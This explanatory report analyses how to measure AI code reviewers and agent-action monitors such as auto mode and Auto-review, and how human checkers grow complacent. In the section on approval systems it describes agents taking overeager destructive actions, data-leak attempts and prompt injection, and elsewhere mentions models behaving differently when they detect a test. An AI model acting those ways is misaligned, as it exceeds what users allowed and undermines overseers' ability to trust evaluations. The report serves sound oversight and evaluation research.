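### Planting defects

Testers take a change they believe is correct and make a copy with one defect. They confirm that the defect is real by finding a test that the original passes and the copy fails. The reviewer gets one of the two versions without knowing which. The copies measure recall, and the originals measure how often the reviewer rejects good work. If testers do this alongside live work, software must also block the merge of any defective copy that the reviewer approves.

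People can write the defects by hand, or a program can generate them. Engineers devised mutation testing to check whether a set of software tests would detect errors. A program makes one small change to the code at a time, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to".

The oldest routine use of planted tests is in airport baggage screening. X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, then show screeners whether they spotted the threat. Managers can therefore keep measuring how often screeners detect threats, even though real bombs almost never come through.

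Planted defects can also be used to estimate how many real defects remain, which software engineers call error seeding. Suppose the reviewer finds 285 of 300 planted defects, or 95%, and in the same work finds 38 real ones that people confirm. If it finds both kinds at the same rate, there were 38 / 0.95 = 40 real defects, and it missed two.

A reviewer should get credit for catching a planted defect only if it names that defect, because a reviewer that objects to nearly everything will flag most defective work by accident. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had models review hardware designs written as code. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the defective designs as defective but gave the right reason for only 41%.

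Planting one defect at a time is also safer. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a Llama model found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one each, but only 46% in files with nine. And testers can be wrong about what they planted. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an error in its own answer key, which arose because one tampered record can break several rules at once.

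### Replaying past incidents

A replay tests the reviewer on a defect that has already caused an incident. Engineers find the change that introduced the defect, restore the code as it stood at the time, remove everything that came later, and run the reviewer on the change.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and concluded that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of them. The company does not say how many incidents there were or how it decided what counted as a catch.

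OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a similar exercise in more detail. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, rebuilt pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran OpenAI's Codex on each. It then asked the engineers responsible for those incidents whether the comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than ten cases, or about 22%. That implies roughly 50 incidents and a 95% interval from about 13% to 35%, which includes Anthropic's figure of one third. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so vague comments may have looked more useful to them than they would have been beforehand. OpenAI also published the result to promote its product.

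Neither figure measures the reviewer's recall on all defects, because the sample includes only bugs that had already passed the company's other checks. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change merged and 500 that people discovered only afterwards, all from well-known open-source projects. The best AI reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second within its top five comments.

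A replay of incidents therefore estimates what an AI reviewer would add to the existing checks, but it can't show what would happen if the AI replaced them. Going by the data from Yang and colleagues, an organisation that replaced human review with the best AI reviewer would catch many bugs that people miss, but would also miss a fifth of the bugs that people catch.

Another weakness of replays is that the model may have read about the bug or its fix during training. Yang and colleagues deleted the later history of each project and restricted internet access, but these steps can't remove what a model already remembers. They also tested reviewers on 800 bugs from one large company's private code, which the models can't have seen. The reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on these than on the open-source bugs. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the change itself (22.8%, against 46.1%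 in the open-source projects), but this accounted for only a fifth of the gap. Memory and the private code's reliance on specialised knowledge may each explain some of the rest.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered defects from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release animals, then count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software inspectors adopted it after work by Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one catch. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examined its use on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions.

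Suppose reviewer A finds *n*₁ real defects, reviewer B finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are on both lists. If B's chance of finding a defect doesn't depend on whether A found it, then B's success rate on A's list, *m*/*n*₁, estimates B's recall on all defects. Dividing B's total by that recall gives the estimated number of defects:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which also works when the lists don't overlap.

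If two reviewers each find 58 defects and 34 are on both lists, the estimated total is 58 × 58 / 34, or about 99. Together they have found 82, so about 17 remain. If 49 are on both lists, the estimated total drops to about 69. They have then found 67, so only about two seem to remain.

That second result could be badly wrong. Suppose the code really contains 100 defects, 60 of them easy and 40 hard, and each reviewer independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average each finds 58, with 49 on both lists. The formula puts the number missed by both at two, when the true number is 33. Written with the covariance from earlier sections, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the chances that each reviewer finds a given defect, the estimate is roughly

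$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{E[r_1]\,E[r_2]}{E[r_1]\,E[r_2]+\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)}$$

A positive covariance always makes the estimated total number of defects too low. The two lists alone can't reveal this error, because their overlap can be large whether the reviewers have found nearly every defect or only the same easy ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides a real case in which the total is known. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each and ran its automated approval system on the same commands. The testers blocked 143, the system blocked 937, and both blocked 137. The formula estimates the total as 143 × 937 / 137, or 978 commands, which implies that about 35 got past both, when 110 actually did. If the testers and the system had made their catches independently, they would have had about 127 in common, so ten extra shared catches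 were enough to make the formula miss two-thirds of the commands that got past both.

The same bias appears in Yang and colleagues' study of human and AI reviewers. People caught 500 of the 1,000 bugs, because the researchers selected equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed. The best AI reviewer caught 719, including 398 that people also caught. The formula estimates that both missed 82 bugs, but the actual number was 179.

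False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. In ecology, a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which makes the population look larger than it is. If reviewer A had reported 20 unnoticed false alarms along with the 58 real defects, the estimate in the second example would rise from 69 to 92. It would be closer to the truth only because two errors partly cancelled. People should therefore confirm the findings before using the formula. If the reviewers are likely to find the same defects easy, the result is best treated as a probable minimum for the number of defects that remain.

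### How well code reviewers do on labelled defects

Current results depend heavily on what the reviewer has to read. Most models miss almost no defects in short programs with a written specification, but even good reviewers miss a large share of the defects in real pull requests.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced reported defects in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best systems it tested, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of these defects. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested newer models on short Python and Java functions.

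| Source | Material | Defects found | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 pull requests with a defect reported later | about 33% (best systems) | not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 open-source pull requests with a known bug | 71.9% (best system) | not measured |
| Mahmud | 114 pairs of small hardware designs | at least 96.5% for 11 of 12 models | 2% to 59% |
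| Farrag | short functions, verdict only | 99.0% (six models together) | 3.7% after label corrections |

Much of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from better models. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, which found 33.4% of the bugs that people had discovered after merging. Pereira and colleagues ran it differently on the same sort of bug and got 33.7%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, recall rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5.

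Reviewers built on six leading models opened the file with the defect 95.6% of the time but correctly diagnosed the defect only 56.2% of the time. They did worse on large changes and on bugs not visible in the change itself. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described what it was supposed to do.

Some benchmarks take their labels from human reviewers' comments. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers found only about 40% of the issues that people had raised. An AI reviewer gets no credit in such a test for finding defects that the people missed. A reviewer whose comments are useful may still find few defects. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, automated judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

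When harmful defects are rare, even a low rate of false rejection produces many false alarms. With Farrag's corrected figures and a base rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would catch 99 of the 100 defective submissions in a pool of 100,000 but also reject about 3,700 correct ones, so only one rejection in 38 would be right. Running the same reviewer again would not remove most of these errors. Mahmud had three models judge each design five times, and each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of designs. Taking the majority verdict never improved accuracy.

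### What wrong labels do to the results

Farrag's study reached its low false-rejection rate only after a long search for labelling mistakes. The study repeated Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which found that models reject correct code very often, especially when asked for an explanation and a fix. With that prompt, false rejections averaged 60.7% in Jin and Chen's results. Farrag's newer models rejected 20.3% of correct code under the same scoring.

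Farrag then checked the labels. One set of tests defined its checks but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, and so did 252 defective ones. With stronger tests, false rejections came to 16.0% with the longer prompt and 10.6% with a simple yes-or-no question. But 79 of the "correct" programs that had survived this audit turned out to fail on valid inputs. After corrections, the rates were 5.9% and 3.7%. Many of the apparent false alarms had been real catches. (The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag mostly looked for defects in programs that a model had rejected.)

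Wrong labels can also create false misses. Six of the designs labelled defective in Mahmud's original set of 120 worked correctly and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of all the misses, and they made most models appear especially likely to miss defects in one code generator's output. Testers should look at the individual misses before concluding that a reviewer is weak on some kind of defect.

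### Miss rates of systems that approve agents' actions

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published test results for systems that decide whether a coding agent may take an action. Anthropic's auto mode checks potentially damaging commands from its agent Claude Code. OpenAI's Auto-review handles requests from Codex to act outside a sandbox, the restricted area where the agent normally works.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by deleting something that was in its way. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send private data to outsiders. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls.

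With only 52 real cases, the first figure is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the system and choose between designs, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" but had not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

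Auto mode works in two stages. The first, a quick filter, missed only 6.6% of the real overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second reconsiders whatever the filter blocks. It removes most of the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

OpenAI's figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The safety tests used synthetic cases because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. One test covers prompt injection, in which something the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to turn it against the user.

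| System | Test | Cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first tests | real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode, first tests | generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | one dangerous command per tester | 1,053 | 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | not given | 7% |
| Auto-review | synthetic overeager actions | not given | 9.7% |
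| Auto-review | synthetic prompt injection | not given | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | MonitoringBench, hard version | not given | 3.9% |

The rows don't show which system is better, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what they count. On MonitoringBench, for instance, Auto-review gets credit if it rejects any action in a long series, even if it approves the rest. Its miss rate on prompt injection would rise from 0.7% to 9.8% if deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of those extra misses were not serious and that their researchers often agreed with the approvals.

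The 7% is auto mode's average miss rate on attacks by Apollo, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened auto mode against some of them. The rate was 12% before that. The average includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen, the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks auto mode had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set was also 12% at first, it fell to about 8%.

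A test with no failures has the same problems as a clean record. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude models running in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario always give the same result, only 72 attempts count, and the bound is 4.1%. The result also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because only about 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

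All these miss rates apply only to actions the system reviews. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, routine actions inside the sandbox run without review. In an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and Auto-review checked the other 720. Auto mode likewise lets the agent edit files in the user's project without a check.

### Whether the results carry over to real defects

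Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 hardware designs. Each had one version with a real mistake by a code-writing model and another with a small alteration made by a program. In 504 reviews of each version, the twelve models missed the real mistake 28 times and the planted one 9 times. A real mistake is harder to notice than an altered symbol because it is in code that the code-writing model wrote to look right.

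*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with reviewers' F1 score falling from 0.847 on synthetic bugs to 0.066 on real ones. The synthetic bugs were also small and of familiar kinds, so the gap may not be due to planting alone, and Mahmud's comparison is better evidence of planting's effect. Auto mode's error rate was also higher on real cases (17%) than on generated ones (5.7%), but the two sets involved different dangers.

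Testers can respond by making planted defects more realistic. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of planted bugs on a five-point scale, from open sabotage justified by made-up comments to subtle, honest mistakes. Testers could report recall separately for each rating. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn working code into buggy code. Its results suggest that these bugs resemble real ones more closely than bugs a model inserts on request.

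Another response is to measure the gap and correct for it. In Mahmud's comparison, models missed real mistakes about three times as often as planted ones. If the same ratio held for the reviewer that found 285 of 300 planted defects, it would miss about 16% of real defects instead of 5%. The 38 real defects it found would then imply a total of 45, with seven missed instead of two. The ratio is imprecise because it is based on only nine missed alterations. A company would also have to measure its own. Even without a correction, a poor result is informative, because a reviewer that misses many easy planted defects is unlikely to do better on hard ones.

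The source of the defects may also share the reviewer's blind spots. A model that plants defects will plant the kinds it can think of, and a reviewer built on the same model will probably recognise them. Pereira and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 filter out defects it judged impossible to detect from the code, which may have removed some that a person could have found. Yang and colleagues point out that labels written by language models can't measure performance on bugs that such models miss. One of the reference programs Farrag used to check answers contained the same defect as the program under test.

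The remedy is to take defects from several sources and score them separately. Suppose a reviewer finds 98 of 100 defects planted by its own model, 97 of 100 planted by another model and 90 of 100 taken from past incidents. The total is again 285 of 300, but the 95% interval on recall for defects like those in the incidents is 83% to 94%. Separate scores still don't measure recall on defects that no model has planted and no person has discovered.

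A model may also detect that it is being tested and review more carefully than usual. Tests often contain clues, such as a textbook exercise in place of a real project, or a comment that excuses an obvious flaw. Removing the clues helps, as does planting defects in live work. Testers can also compare how the reviewer treats harmless items in tests and in ordinary use. If auto mode blocked 4% of harmless commands in a test but 0.4% in ordinary use, the test would be making it stricter, and its recall in the test wouldn't predict its recall in use. Equal rates wouldn't rule out detection, since a model might notice only the planted items. Replays are less prone to this problem because the changes were once ordinary work, though a model that was trained on accounts of the incident may still identify them.

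## How people check automation that rarely fails

Many organisations rely on a person to catch some of the defects that an AI reviewer misses. If the AI misses 10% of harmful defects and a person who reads the same code misses 30%, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that only 3% get past both. This estimate assumes that people read AI-approved code as carefully as any other code, and that the defects the AI missed are no harder for them to see than the rest. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions in simulated cockpits, baggage searches and breast screening, and found that both tend to be wrong.

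### Watching a system that usually works

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system by people who have seen it work well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine was meant to detect system malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

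After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, both groups detected failures very well. Complacency therefore seems to arise only when other tasks compete for attention, as they do for an engineer who approves changes between stretches of other work. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so predictable behaviour may be enough to cause complacency, even without a long run of success.

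In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. A related problem, automation bias, leads people to miss problems because the aid raised no alarm (errors of omission) or to act on its wrong advice (errors of commission). It affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. A company therefore can't expect much from a reminder to read AI-approved changes carefully, or from a second approver who also sees the AI's approval.

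### Rare defects are easy to miss

Even without automation, people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to search images for a target and varying how often one was present. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

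A good AI reviewer leaves fewer defects for the person who checks after it, and people miss a larger share of defects when they are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 changes contain a harmful defect, and people reading code miss defects at the rates in that experiment. A person working alone would miss 16% of the defects and let 160 through. If an AI reviewer first blocks 900 of the defective changes, the person sees 100 defects among 9,100 changes, or about 1.1%. When defects are that rare, the person misses about 30% of them, so about 30 get through rather than the 16 expected at a 16% miss rate. Even 30 is far fewer than the 160 that get through when the person works alone.

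Kunar describes two changes in behaviour that may explain the effect. People stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking shows that they more often fail to look at the target. They also want more evidence before they report one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that such misses are easy to reduce because people get used to answering "absent" and press the key too quickly. According to Kunar, later experiments removed those slips and still found that people missed more targets when targets were rare. Letting engineers take back an approval would help when they had pressed the button too quickly, but not when they had missed a problem because they never read the file.

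Professionals show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed a much smaller share.

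The rarity of a particular kind of target matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game's simulated luggage. Players had 78 items to look for, and 30 of them each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 27% of these rare items and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the items looked. Still, an engineer who sees ordinary bugs every day may be poorly prepared to spot a deliberately hidden back door, because they may never have seen one in real work.

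All these tasks involve finding something in a picture. A code reviewer also has to work out what a program does, so the size of the effect could be quite different in code review. The two mechanisms seem likely to carry over, since a person can stop too early or explain away a doubt in either kind of work.

### When the computer's prompts are wrong

In breast screening, specialists work with software much as a person works behind an AI reviewer. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram to examine, and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when the software misses a cancer.

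Alberdi and colleagues started from a British trial in which 50 specialists read 180 cases, once with the software's marks and once without. The marks had no significant effect on average accuracy. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial, too few to show how people respond to its failures. The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. They tried to make the new set resemble the cases in the original trial.

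Twenty readers from the trial saw the new cases with the software's marks and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, Alberdi and colleagues showed them without the marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
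| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers on images with no marks. Experienced colleagues later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers when they used the software and 54% when they did not, so invisible cancers do not explain the difference.

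Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the first and could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. Readers with the software recalled fewer patients of every kind, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly, so they may just have been less willing to recall patients in general. That doesn't easily explain why the gap between the groups grew from 9 points on correctly marked cancers to 25 points on unmarked ones, though the unmarked cases were also harder.

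Readers may have stopped searching sooner when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The software's makers intended it only to point out places to look, so it was a mistake to take a missing mark as a sign that something was harmless. An engineer could make the same mistake with an AI reviewer whose developers, like OpenAI's, have instructed it not to report low-confidence findings.

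### Calibrated trust and complacency

Checking less is sometimes the right response to a good record. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much will rely on it too much, and those who trust it too little will waste effort or stop using it. Lee and See also ask how closely trust follows differences in ability between functions and over time. An engineer who trusts an AI reviewer equally on spelling corrections and login code could have the right level of trust on average, but too little for the spelling and too much for the login code.

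A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to stop checking. Let *q* be the chance that an AI-approved change contains a harmful defect, *g* the chance that a person who reads the change catches it, *L* the harm avoided and *c* the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile if

$$q\,g\,L > c$$

Suppose a person reading changes that an AI reviewer has approved catches half of the harmful defects, each missed defect leads to 1,000 hours of work, and reading a change takes 15 minutes. Reading then saves time on average if more than one in 2,000 approved changes contains a harmful defect. By the rule of three, 6,000 approvals without a failure would support the claim that the rate is lower than that, provided every failure is discovered. After 500 clean approvals, the upper bound is still about 12 times that rate, so an engineer who stops reading then is trusting the reviewer more than its record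 justifies, unless they have other evidence about it.

Complacency means that people check a system less than its track record justifies. It is hard to diagnose from the amount of checking alone, because calibrated and complacent readers both approve faster and comment less as a system improves. Both also miss a planted defect in a change they don't read.

If a company replaces the AI reviewer's model or the reviewer starts making visible mistakes, a calibrated reader will go back to checking, while a complacent one will carry on as before. Calibrated readers should also keep reading risky code closely while they skim the rest. Independent auditors can compare the amount of checking with the share of approved changes that turn out to be defective. If checking has halved while that share has stayed the same, the quality of the work does not justify the reduction.

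Alberdi and colleagues have some evidence on how people respond when software starts missing more. The software missed between 27% and 35% of the cancers in each set of cases in the British trial, but two-thirds of those in the new set. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the share of missed cancers was the same as before, and five found the marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones. These readers did not adjust to the software's higher miss rate, but Alberdi and colleagues describe no feedback on the right answers, so even a careful reader might not have noticed the decline. People who check work after an AI reviewer are in a similar position as long as its misses stay hidden.

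### How people review AI-written code

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% started with less trust in the AI's changes, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained at the end, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

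Experiments give less reason to think that labelling code "AI-written" improves checking. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the label named a person or an AI as the author, and found no clear effect on the decisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In another study, with 28 participants, people did more of some kinds of checking when told that a language model had written the code. Labels may prompt people to check more carefully without helping them recognize errors.

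Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined how reviewing changes with experience. They used about seven months of records from popular open-source projects in 2025 and selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. They ordered these people's 11,429 reviews by each person's experience and divided them into ten groups, from earliest to latest.

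| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. Even in the latest tenth, most reviews did not end in approval, so the typical reviewer was not approving everything.

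Yu and colleagues tested some benign explanations for the trend. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, so the reviewers were not getting smaller jobs. The trend also seems specific to AI-written code. In January, reviewers in these projects approved 31% of AI-written changes and 38% of human-written ones. By June, they approved AI-written changes about ten percentage points more often than human-written ones. The low approval rate for AI-written changes in January fits the distrust that Rahman and colleagues found in their survey. That survey may describe people who are new to reviewing AI-written code better than people who have done a hundred reviews.

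Better code would produce much the same pattern, and the study did not measure code quality. All four main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply, whereas the fall in comments suggests they inspected less. They found a strong link between the two trends: the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write, so better code would raise approvals and reduce comments even if everyone read just as carefully. Their test for rational trust is also too strict, because it can be sensible to inspect less when defects become rarer.

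The data also can't show how long anyone spent reading. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects longer queues. Yu and colleagues conclude that people became habituated as their workload grew. That is plausible, but to establish it, someone would have to examine the approved changes to see whether the experienced reviewers missed a larger share of defects.

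People who supervise coding agents also approve most of what they see. Anthropic reported in its account of building auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. This need not mean they are careless, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's later test is better evidence of careless approval, because it used dangerous commands and the paid testers allowed 86% of them. The testers were plainly a weak check, although they had less at stake than people protecting their own files.

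Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That could be calibrated trust, if they notice the right things. But they are also monitoring a system that mostly works while they do something else, and Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency under those conditions.

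### Loss of checking skill

An engineer who reads mainly code that an AI has already approved sees few defects and gets little practice finding them. As a result, the engineer may no longer be able to check carefully, even when they want to.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

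The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to find growths without the software. But the study did not assign examinations at random. After the software arrived, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors' workload may also have changed. The detection rate also doesn't directly count missed growths. Even if the software caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to searching less hard, still expecting prompts when they worked without the software. In that case the damage might be quick to reverse.

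Either explanation is a problem for an organisation that relies on AI review. If the organisation switches off its AI reviewer after finding a serious fault in it, its engineers may do worse on the first day than they did before the AI arrived. That would make their old detection rate a poor estimate of how well the fallback will work.

### How human and AI misses become correlated

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treat the person and the computer as two parts of one system. The person's chance of failing on a case depends on whether the computer failed on it:

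$$P(H) = P(H\mid \text{computer right})\,P(\text{computer right}) + P(H\mid \text{computer wrong})\,P(\text{computer wrong})$$

Here *H* is the event that the person makes the wrong decision. If an AI reviewer blocks every defect it finds, only the second term matters, because a defect escapes only when both the AI and the person miss it. The useful measure of the person is therefore their miss rate on defects the AI missed, which can be much higher than their average miss rate.

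The screening data from Alberdi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the difference. Readers without the software missed 32% of all the cancers, but 43% of those the software had missed. Readers who saw the software's marks missed 61% of that second group. If an AI reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 defects and people behave like those readers, they would miss about 43 of the 100 when working without the AI's output and about 61 when they see it. They would miss about 32 if the defects the AI missed were no harder for people to find than defects in general.

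| Assumption about the person | Miss rate on the AI's misses | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Misses them at the average rate for all cases | 32% | 32 |
| Finds the same cases hard, but does not see the verdict | 43% | 43 |
| Finds the same cases hard and sees the verdict first | 61% | 61 |

Almost twice as many defects escape on these figures as simple multiplication would give. The first part of the increase comes from shared difficulty and the second from seeing the AI's verdict, although some of the rise from 43% to 61% may be due to the stricter group of readers.

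In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, human testers were worse at catching the commands that the automated system also missed. They blocked 15% of the commands the system caught but only 5% of those it let through, so they were least useful where a second check was most needed.

In ordinary work, people often review code that an AI has also reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts 5,350 AI-written pull requests with at least one human reviewer, and an AI had also reviewed 75% of them. The count doesn't show who reviewed first, but an AI reviewer usually finishes within minutes, so many of those people probably saw its comments before they formed their own view.

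Complacency can also cancel out an improvement in the AI. If the AI misses 10% of defects and people catch half of those, 5% escape. If a better model misses only 5% but people stop checking its work, 5% still escape, even though tests of the AI alone would show an improvement.

Improving the software helps most on the cases where people depend on it. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but realistic numbers for a screening system that misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth of their previous number lowers the overall miss rate only to 18.7%, since people find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on hard cases, which make up a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1%. A company that keeps people in the process should therefore judge a new AI reviewer more by whether it finds what those people overlook than by its average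 score.

### What improves human checking

The obvious remedy for the second kind of correlation is to hide the AI's verdict until the person has reached their own. Asking people to look at the work first is not enough. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before turning to the software's marked printouts, but they had the printouts beside them.

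Kunar tested the effect of requiring people to search a mammogram before seeing the software's marks. University students without medical training searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 images and left 20 without a mark. In one condition the marks appeared with the image, and in another they appeared only after people had searched it. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, and raised no more false alarms. In a separate experiment, people could ask for the marks after a first look, but did so on only 34% of images. Making a tool optional may therefore protect people's judgment but lose them most of its help.

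Engineers who search a change before seeing the AI's review may search less thoroughly because they expect the AI to catch what they miss. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people covered less of the image on their first look if they knew that software would check it afterwards than if they had no software. Because a blind reading cannot remove shared difficulty, it would reduce the escapes in the table above from 61 to 43, not to 32. It also takes more of the person's time, because they have to look for defects that the AI has already found. A company could limit the extra work by hiding the verdict only on its riskiest changes and on a random sample of the rest.

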